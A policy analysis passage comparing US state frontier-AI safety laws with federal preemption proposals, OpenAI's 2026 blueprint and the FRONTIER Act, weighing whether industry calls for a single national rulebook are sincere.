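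New York's RAISE Act drew a cooler response. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised it on X as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies, though he said Anthropic had taken no official position. The point about small companies was weak, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. His complaint about breadth matched the one Anthropic had made about SB 1047.

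The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline Anthropic had tried to change in California. SB 53 gave them the 15 days Anthropic had asked for. This suggests that Anthropic cared about the details it said it cared about, but it also means the company endorsed the state bill that required less of it.

Clark was criticising the version that the legislature passed, before the governor negotiated changes and signed it in December, so his posts are poor evidence of what Anthropic thinks of the current law. Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had established best practices. That period began in August 2026, so a better test is whether Anthropic's proposals from that year include such rules.

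## The argument for one national rulebook

Supporters of a single national rulebook argue that one set of AI rules would cost companies and their customers less than fifty state ones, even if every state's rules were sensible. Amending a state bill can't fully answer this objection, because a legislator can delete a badly drafted clause but can't stop other states from passing different laws. Anthropic preferred national rules to a patchwork even as it endorsed SB 53, and Meta complained of fragmentation when it fought SB 1047. Whether the charge of inconsistency is fair depends on whether the companies and groups making this argument want the same duties everywhere or no duties anywhere.

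### The case at its strongest

Some state laws conflict. On 1 December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told a conference panel that some online safety laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his worry that states will define AI products differently. If one state counts a program that ranks job applicants as AI and its neighbour does not, a vendor has to work out which law applies to each customer and may have to sell two versions. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives the example of a contractor whose California and Texas offices cannot work together on the same AI tool because the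 two states' rules conflict.

Compliance burdens small firms most because much of its cost is fixed. A lawyer charges about the same to explain a reporting form to a company of twelve people as to one of twelve thousand. Schruers said some services might leave states where compliance was too difficult.

A large company can avoid dealing with differences between state laws by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. But then one legislature sets the rules for customers in other states, who never voted for it. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complain that this already happens to nationwide businesses. The problem is worse for AI models than for most products because a developer usually releases one model to the whole country at once.

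### How big the patchwork is

Using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures, CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted. The number introduced is a poor measure of legal burden because bills that fail impose no duties. Massachusetts lawmakers, for example, introduced 54 bills and enacted none.

Other counts vary widely because researchers count different things. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database and found 219 AI laws signed in 2025, more than CCIA did. They noted that some AI bills only create a task force or allocate money. They also cited a tracker limited to bills that regulate private companies in general, which listed 56 bills in July 2025, six of them passed. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation,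 counted 26 new laws with broad private-sector mandates in *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). A national business therefore faced between half a dozen and a few dozen substantial new laws that year, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than a thousand bills.

CCIA's count of 131 laws is almost irrelevant to frontier developers because none of them was a frontier safety law. CCIA's data ran to 10 July 2025, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

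### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. He published the figure on 28 November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. He reached it in two steps:

1. **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive on average. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent, which would make them 3 percent more productive overall, and that competition would pass the saving on to the government.
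2. **Higher tax revenue, $561 billion.** Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener took 17.3 percent of the extra output each year, the usual federal share.

The second step supplies nearly all of the total, and it is wrong. Penn Wharton estimated what AI would add to the economy, but Wagener's table presents that entire gain as the result of preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036 if states kept their laws. His text claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefit beyond the decade, and he gives no evidence for that.

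The two steps also contradict each other. In the first, preemption raises AI adoption by 20 percent. If it also raised Penn Wharton's gain by 20 percent, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion and the total saving about $150 billion. That would still be a large sum, but it would depend on a 20 percent figure that Wagener assumed rather than measured.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The November estimate was more than double that, even though Wagener cut his assumption about AI's effect on productivity from 25 percent to 15 percent. In May he assumed AI's contribution to the economy would stay at $120 billion a year, while in November he assumed it would grow to $659 billion by 2035. Neither estimate uses the cost of complying with any state law.

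Nobody independent of the industry seems to have published an estimate of what the frontier laws cost to obey. Crenshaw and Richards say that a small business in California will pay nearly $16,000 a year, but that figure covers privacy and cybersecurity rules. Their estimate that 92,000 jobs could disappear comes from applying Colorado's 2024 AI law, since replaced, to the whole country. Their finding that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state laws is better evidence of worry than of actual costs.

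### Three frontier laws compared

Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The table compares the Illinois law with California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and with New York's amended law, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois details come from guides by two law firms, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

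| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Ten required topics | Same ten topics | Ten topics, from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
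| Deadline when lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Ownership statement and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS grouped Illinois with California at 15 days for incident reports, but both law firms give 72 hours for the law as passed.

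A developer could comply with all three states' laws through one programme built to the strictest rule on each point. It would write one safety framework and publish one report with each new model, since all three laws allow a system card (the technical document developers already publish at release) to serve as the report if it contains the required information. It would report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's longer deadline. The incident reports go to an emergency office in California, the financial regulator in New York, and the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois, but all three states require the same four facts: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Sending these facts to four offices would be a small burden during an emergency.

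The audit would fit into the same programme. Illinois's auditor checks whether a company follows the law's framework requirements, and neither California's nor New York's law prohibits hiring one. The remaining differences are mostly paperwork, such as the ownership statements.

The frontier laws are very different from Schruers's age verification example, in which obeying one requirement makes it harder to obey another. They vary in how much they require, and a company that does more to comply with Illinois's law doesn't break California's. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, although it warns developers to plan for the remaining differences. Morrison Foerster advises its clients to start from the documents they prepared for California or New York.

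The harm to small firms is also hard to find here. Only companies above the revenue line must publish a framework or hire an auditor. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that a smaller developer whose model crosses the computing threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents. However, few small companies could pay for a training run that large.

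New York achieved much of this harmony by weakening its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the state cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced its definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. Legislators can make laws uniform by weakening the strict ones as easily as by strengthening the lax ones, so a company that asks for uniformity may be hoping for weaker rules.

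The better argument for a federal law is that a developer who can manage three similar state laws may still reasonably worry that later ones will be very different. New York's regulator can write its own rules under the RAISE Act, while California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, so the two laws could diverge even if neither legislature passes another bill. Michigan's HB 4668 would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over a year. CSIS also found that the Michigan bill lets the developer decide whether and how to report incidents.

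### OpenAI's request to California

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to harmonize its rules. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to a state law that builders blame for long delays.

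The European half of this proposal was reasonable. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The EU code also requires outside evaluations, with some exceptions, while SB 53 as signed does not. A company that fully complied with the code would probably meet most of California's requirements.

The federal half was a much larger request. A developer needed to do only one of the two, and OpenAI had already committed to let CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate its models' national security capabilities. Lehane did not say that such an agreement would have to include publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers. If California had accepted the proposal as written, OpenAI could have complied with the state's law without doing anything new. Lehane also asked that companies get credit for signing an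 agreement, whether or not they kept to its terms.

SB 53 as signed has a narrower version of the same idea. California may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that does so breaks California's law if it breaks the federal rule. New York copied this but also requires developers to send the state each federal report. Illinois extended it to risk mitigation and audits, and any federal rule that replaces the state's duties there must require audits too. All three states therefore accept the principle behind Lehane's letter, provided the substitute is as demanding as the duty it replaces.

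Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, went further. It would have treated a developer that had written its own safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU code or made a qualifying federal agreement.

### The 2025 moratorium

Congress could also make the rules uniform by banning state AI laws without replacing them, since no state would then have any. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium of this kind into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

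House Republicans tried again in November to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, this time through the defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. S&P Global (2025) listed President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as supporters of a moratorium. Republican opponents helped defeat this attempt too, and Belanger (2025) reported in early December, in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, that the measure had been dropped.

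Support for a moratorium on state laws is the clearest evidence of what someone means by harmonization. A company that mainly objects to differences between states has no reason to prefer no rules to a single national standard, and it could have asked Congress to pass the standard and the ban together. CCIA supported preemption in both May and November 2025, when the proposals would have removed state duties without creating federal ones for frontier developers. In its November paper, CCIA wrote that preemption would prevent inconsistencies between states "or unduly high regulatory burdens in particular states". The second phrase shows that CCIA also objects to how burdensome the rules are, and it would still have that complaint if all fifty states copied Illinois's law word for word.

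Supporters could answer that the ban was a temporary step towards a federal law. A coalition organised by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, made this case to Congress in January 2026. Its *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks for a limited period of preemption "while a durable national framework is developed". But once the state laws are gone, companies have less reason to press for a federal one, and Congress has no deadline. Passing the federal standard first, or at the same time, would give the same uniformity without a gap between the state and federal laws. Ten years is also very long for a temporary measure in this field. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who spoke beside Schruers, said that even three years was "a lifetime in AI".

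Some people in the industry defend preemption without promising anything in return. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, says that Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of an industry super PAC, supports preemption even without federal consumer protections specific to AI. He thinks existing law on fraud and product liability is enough. This position is coherent, but it is a case for fewer rules, so people who hold it can't claim to oppose state bills only because a national rulebook would be better.

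The test counts most directly against the trade groups. CFO Dive names Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google among the companies CCIA lobbies for, so the test applies indirectly to Google and Meta. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, which in August 2025 asked California to recognise other rules rather than have none.

### Executive Order 14365

After Congress dropped preemption from the defense bill, Trump tried to achieve some of it through an order he signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

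Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president cannot eliminate state laws. The order could not do so by itself, because it directs federal agencies, and a state law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state repeals it or Congress displaces it. The Federal Trade Commission later sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. EPIC also disputes the commission's authority to preempt state law.

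The order has done little to slow state laws on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* calls it the first major state AI law to pass despite the order. Illinois followed in July.

As a way to create one national rulebook, the order has the same main fault as the moratorium. The task force can only remove state laws, so if it won every case, frontier developers would have no AI-specific rules rather than one national set. The White House did ask Congress for a national law in March 2026, but it wanted a "minimally burdensome" one that would also block future state laws.

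### Reverse federalism

By July 2026 OpenAI was describing state laws as a path to a national standard. In a process it calls *reverse federalism*, one state passes a frontier AI law, other states copy its main duties until most developers follow them everywhere, and Congress then adopts the result. Newsom similarly called SB 53 a blueprint for other states.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) bases OpenAI's case on three duties that states should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane praised California for the first disclosure rules, New York for showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois for adding independent checks.

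OpenAI's position had changed considerably since August 2024, when Kwon argued against SB 1047 that severe risks were a federal matter. The three state laws that Lehane praised deal with those risks. Lehane kept part of Kwon's argument, writing that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. But the three laws don't require state officials to test models.

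States largely met the objection by passing similar laws, and OpenAI's stance softened. This is the best evidence that a frontier developer meant what it said about harmonization. But Lehane published his praise nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, when OpenAI could no longer influence whether any of the three bills became law. A letter of support while the bills were in committee would have been stronger evidence, because OpenAI would have risked more by sending it.

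Lehane also warned that without discipline, extra provisions would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork. OpenAI could use that warning to oppose any state that goes beyond its list. But audits are on the list and only Illinois requires them, so California and New York would have to add them for the three states to align. If OpenAI asks both legislatures to do that, it wants uniform duties. Reverse federalism will instead limit state laws without an act of Congress if OpenAI lobbies only against additions.

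### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can displace state laws in two main ways. Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 15 days but doesn't require audits. Under *floor preemption*, the federal rule is a minimum, so it overrides weaker state rules, but New York keeps its 72-hour deadline and Illinois keeps its audits. Under *ceiling preemption*, the federal rule is also the maximum, so it overrides New York's deadline and Illinois's audits too.

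Butler told the December panel that Congress should set a floor by matching the strongest protections any state has, and that courts could settle direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way. Fiefia would divide the work by subject, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states handling children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That is close to the division Kwon proposed in 2024, though Fiefia also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports.

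The White House and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce want something much closer to a ceiling. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized approach across all fifty states, which also suggests a ceiling. Lehane wrote that state and federal efforts should reinforce each other and that state laws would not all be identical, which is consistent with a floor but does not commit OpenAI to one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors first proposed barring new state duties in three areas, and one sponsor has since proposed a floor.

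The industry objects that a federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. This can be true for general AI laws, because two states could still set rules above the federal minimum that conflict with each other. It is mostly false for the frontier laws, because a company that meets the strictest state's rule meets the others too. Under a floor for those laws, a developer would only have to add whatever the strictest state requires beyond the federal minimum, which for now is largely Illinois's audit.

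A ceiling would remove that cost or extend it nationwide, depending on where Congress set it. Schruers told the panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested borrowing from established standards bodies. This concern is fair for audits that evaluate whether a model is safe, but less persuasive for Illinois's audit, which only checks compliance. A trade group that wanted uniformity above all could offer to accept that audit nationwide in exchange for a ceiling.

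## The argument that Congress should act

Even if every state's frontier law were identical, companies could still argue that the federal government should handle severe AI risks, because it has more expertise on weapons than any state and can make rules for the whole country. OpenAI made this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. How a company treats bills in Congress is the fair test of whether it means the argument.

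### What Washington can do that a state can't

The strongest part of the argument is that some tests of AI models require classified information. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, a tester has to know at which steps people usually fail, and governments classify much of that knowledge. State officials without security clearances can't see it.

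Skilled testers are also scarce, as OpenAI pointed out when it opposed SB 1047. The federal testing body, CAISI, already evaluates some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements.

The harm would also cross state lines. *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes the White House as calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". A state that passes a strict law risks losing a developer's business but shares the added safety with the other 49, so states may regulate too little. This is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, though it does little to justify opposing the states that have acted despite that risk.

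All of this supports federal testing of models. It is a much weaker argument against a state law that makes developers publish a safety plan or report accidents, because checking whether a company has published a document doesn't require a security clearance. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would let state attorneys general sue developers to enforce the federal duties. Its sponsors evidently think states can handle enforcement, which OpenAI's Jason Kwon had not wanted California to do.

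The federal advantage is also partly theoretical so far. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, Khan (2026) points out that agencies would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. She estimates that a June 2026 House draft implies about $100 million a year in funding, and she expects CAISI to have more trouble matching industry pay than covering computing costs. Most people who can evaluate frontier models have worked at the companies that build them, so CAISI would also need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

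### What deferring to Congress has meant

Congress had passed no frontier safety law when Kwon told California to leave severe risks to Congress, and it still had not by the start of December 2026. Stopping a state bill on this ground leaves developers without a legal duty until Congress acts. A state law that gives way to a federal one, as SB 1047 would have, avoids that gap.

Federal officials have acted without a law specific to frontier AI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked developers that month to submit advanced models for voluntary review, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model to vetted partners. No state could have done most of this. But these were one administration's decisions about particular models, and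 they gave developers no ongoing duty to test their models.

The White House has also opposed state bills when no federal replacement was ready. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes one example, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah. Its heaviest duties would have fallen on companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could foreseeably be used by children would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

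On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill", so it was not asking for amendments. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. It was close to the law already in force in California, so the problem can hardly have been that its duties were unworkable.

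No AI company wrote that letter, so it doesn't count against any of them, but it weakens the promise that a better federal rule is coming. Five weeks later, on 20 March, the White House published its own plan for Congress, without any legislative text. That plan would leave states free to protect children, which was one of the aims of HB 286.

Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the March plan mentions no duty for developers to test models for catastrophic risks. The plan opposes any new federal body with power to write AI rules and would rely instead on existing regulators for each industry. It calls on Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development or penalise developers for what third parties do with their models. It would also give national security agencies enough technical skill to understand frontier models. The plan contains almost nothing that a company wanting Congress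 to set safety duties could endorse.

### The bills OpenAI endorsed in 2024

None of the three Senate bills that Kwon's letter listed would have imposed requirements on AI developers. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a statutory basis and directed it to develop voluntary standards. The CREATE AI Act would have built a shared computing resource for researchers, and the NSF AI Education Act would have funded scholarships and training.

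Backing the first bill was consistent with OpenAI's argument for federal competence, which depends on a permanent federal testing institute. But OpenAI gave up nothing by endorsing the three bills, all of which died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its support for them is weak evidence of how it would treat a federal bill that bound it.

### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI went much further on 2 June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework. It wanted Congress to make large frontier developers do the following:

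- evaluate models for severe risks and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable
- publish safety frameworks and reports
- pay for an annual compliance audit
- report serious incidents
- secure their models against theft
- protect whistleblowers

It also opposed blanket protection from liability. These are real duties, and most match those in the state laws that OpenAI proposed to build on.

In return, Congress would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", which amounts to a ceiling.

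The main addition to the state laws was a requirement that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Three conditions weakened this requirement. It would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but was "not to approve or block deployments". And if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan's critique of the third condition is the most persuasive part of her commentary. A developer would be most free to release a model when CAISI was most overloaded, so a company worried about catastrophe should want the opposite default, or at least a limited extension. She accepts that keeping one government office from deciding what may be released is a legitimate aim. But a developer that disagreed with CAISI's warning would only have to publish the finding and its own response, which would not stop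 a catastrophic model.

She also worries about timing. Congress can displace state laws in one sentence, but the tests for loss of control and for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better ones, do not exist yet. There is no pool of qualified auditors either. If Congress displaced the state laws first, developers could spend years under neither state nor federal rules. To show how long definitions can take, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

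Some of Khan's objections apply to almost any early proposal. A company can't write the government's tests for it, and Khan wants CAISI to have final authorship of them. OpenAI also wrote that CAISI's duties should grow gradually, which partly addresses the timing problem. The proposal would fully address it if the ceiling on state laws had to wait until CAISI was ready.

### The Great American AI Act

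Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish a safety framework covering both internal use and public release of their models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that penalties would have reached $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft covered whistleblowers, incident reports and independent verification.

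The draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development drew the most opposition. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the clause to attack state laws in court.

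Members of both parties in Congress also objected. The Democrats who lead the House Commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calls federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then split the package. Saxena reported that by September, eleven bills containing most of it had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor.

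### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety provisions, sets duties that increase with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
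| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual compliance audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

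The verifiers are the most ambitious part of the bill. Illinois's audit covers only compliance, so a developer with a weak plan can pass it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have 14 days after receiving the verifier's report to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether those fixes are enough. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe.

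This design has weaknesses. The developer chooses its verifier, and "benefits outweigh risk" is a loose standard when nobody can measure either very well. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Verifiers could still lose their licences, but a firm with little risk of being sued has less reason to give a client bad news.

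If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison.

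The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. After the interventions of June 2026, developers have reason to value that limit. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the verifier model, praised the bill but wanted the government to have tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

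A smaller clause, which would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but never lower it, could matter more over time. If in a few years better methods let developers train a dangerous model with a tenth as much computing, officials would have to wait for Congress to amend the law.

*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion column, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. ARI was more guarded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

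### Section 9(b) and Trahan's rewrite

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud. This restriction is narrower than the one in the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill because of the change, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

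Section 9 is broader than the June ban in other ways. It has no expiry date, whereas the June ban would have expired after three years. It also protects every company that builds an AI model, while the bill's duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require a smaller developer to disclose its tests for catastrophic risk, even though no federal rule would require it. Michigan's pending bill, which covers some cheaper models, would conflict with Section 9.

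The word "new" is also a problem, because the bill doesn't say what a duty must be newer than. On one reading, existing state laws would survive. But the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Courts would probably have to decide whether existing laws survive.

Section 9 has no start date either, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If Section 9 does apply to the three state laws, that delay would create the gap Khan warned about. The House could close it by giving Section 9 and the developer requirements the same start date.

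On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that turns the clause into a floor. Under her version, Utah could pass something like HB 286 and enforce the parts that went beyond the federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by 29 November.

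### Where the developers stand

None of the five leading American developers has a known public position for or against the FRONTIER Act:

- **OpenAI** wrote in September that it expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It did not say which.
- **Anthropic** published its own federal framework in June, under which the government could block a model.
- **Google and Meta** have no known position on the June draft or the bill.
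- **xAI** has none either. It would also gain less from the bill than from the June draft, because Section 9 no longer seems to reach the California training-data law that the company is fighting in court.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits, Saxena reports. That may be true in private. But Congress now has a bill, and if a company that argued for years for congressional action signed a letter supporting it, legislators would have much better evidence than Liccardo's impression.

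OpenAI's silence is the hardest to explain. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good". He endorsed four California bills by number but named no federal bill, although sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks earlier.

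The bill contains most of what he asked for, including independent assessment, incident reports and a focus on a few well-funded companies. OpenAI may have had reasons to wait. Lehane wanted rules based on a model's capabilities, but the bill bases them on computing power and spending. The power to suspend a model also goes beyond the advisory role the blueprint gives CAISI, though Lehane also wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI could reasonably request an amendment on either point, and do so publicly, as Anthropic did with SB 1047.

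His post was still a real change from 2024, when Kwon had asked California to stand aside. OpenAI now wanted binding federal duties, and it asked states to keep legislating until Congress acted. This removes the worst flaw in the federal argument, which was that it left no rule in place in the meantime.

### How this compares with the 2023 licence

| | Altman's licence, May 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
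|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Tests | Model must pass set tests | CAISI evaluates the model, once it has the staff | Developer tests under its own framework, within federal minimum rules |
| Outside experts | Say whether the model meets the standards | Audit compliance and periodically assess the technology | Audit compliance; for the largest developers, judge whether precautions are adequate |
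| If the regulator is late | Developer waits | Developer may release | Release doesn't depend on the regulator |
| Power to stop a model | Agency revokes the licence | None proposed | Commerce Secretary suspends it in an emergency |

OpenAI's blueprint keeps the testing and outside experts from Altman's 2023 plan but drops the licence requirement, so a developer could release a model against CAISI's advice. OpenAI can fairly say that it still wants federal oversight of the most capable models, but that oversight would no longer include the power to block a release.

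The FRONTIER Act would not create a licensing system either, since the government would have to prove its case and its order would expire. But the Act revives more of Altman's plan than the blueprint does, and it would cover models still in training, which a licence for release would not. If OpenAI endorsed the bill with the emergency power intact, that would be the best evidence so far that Altman meant his 2023 request.

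### The accord and the midterms

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Lehane's post, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

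Signing the accord doesn't contradict a call for binding law. It even makes a later refusal harder to defend, since a company that has agreed to an outside auditor can't easily tell Congress that audits are unworkable. But an opponent of the FRONTIER Act could cite the accord to argue that the bill is unnecessary, as CalChamber did with the 2023 White House commitments.

In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members of both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety. The AI Kill Switch Act is another bipartisan bill in the House. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026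 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). SB 1047 had the same requirement, but SB 53 dropped it.

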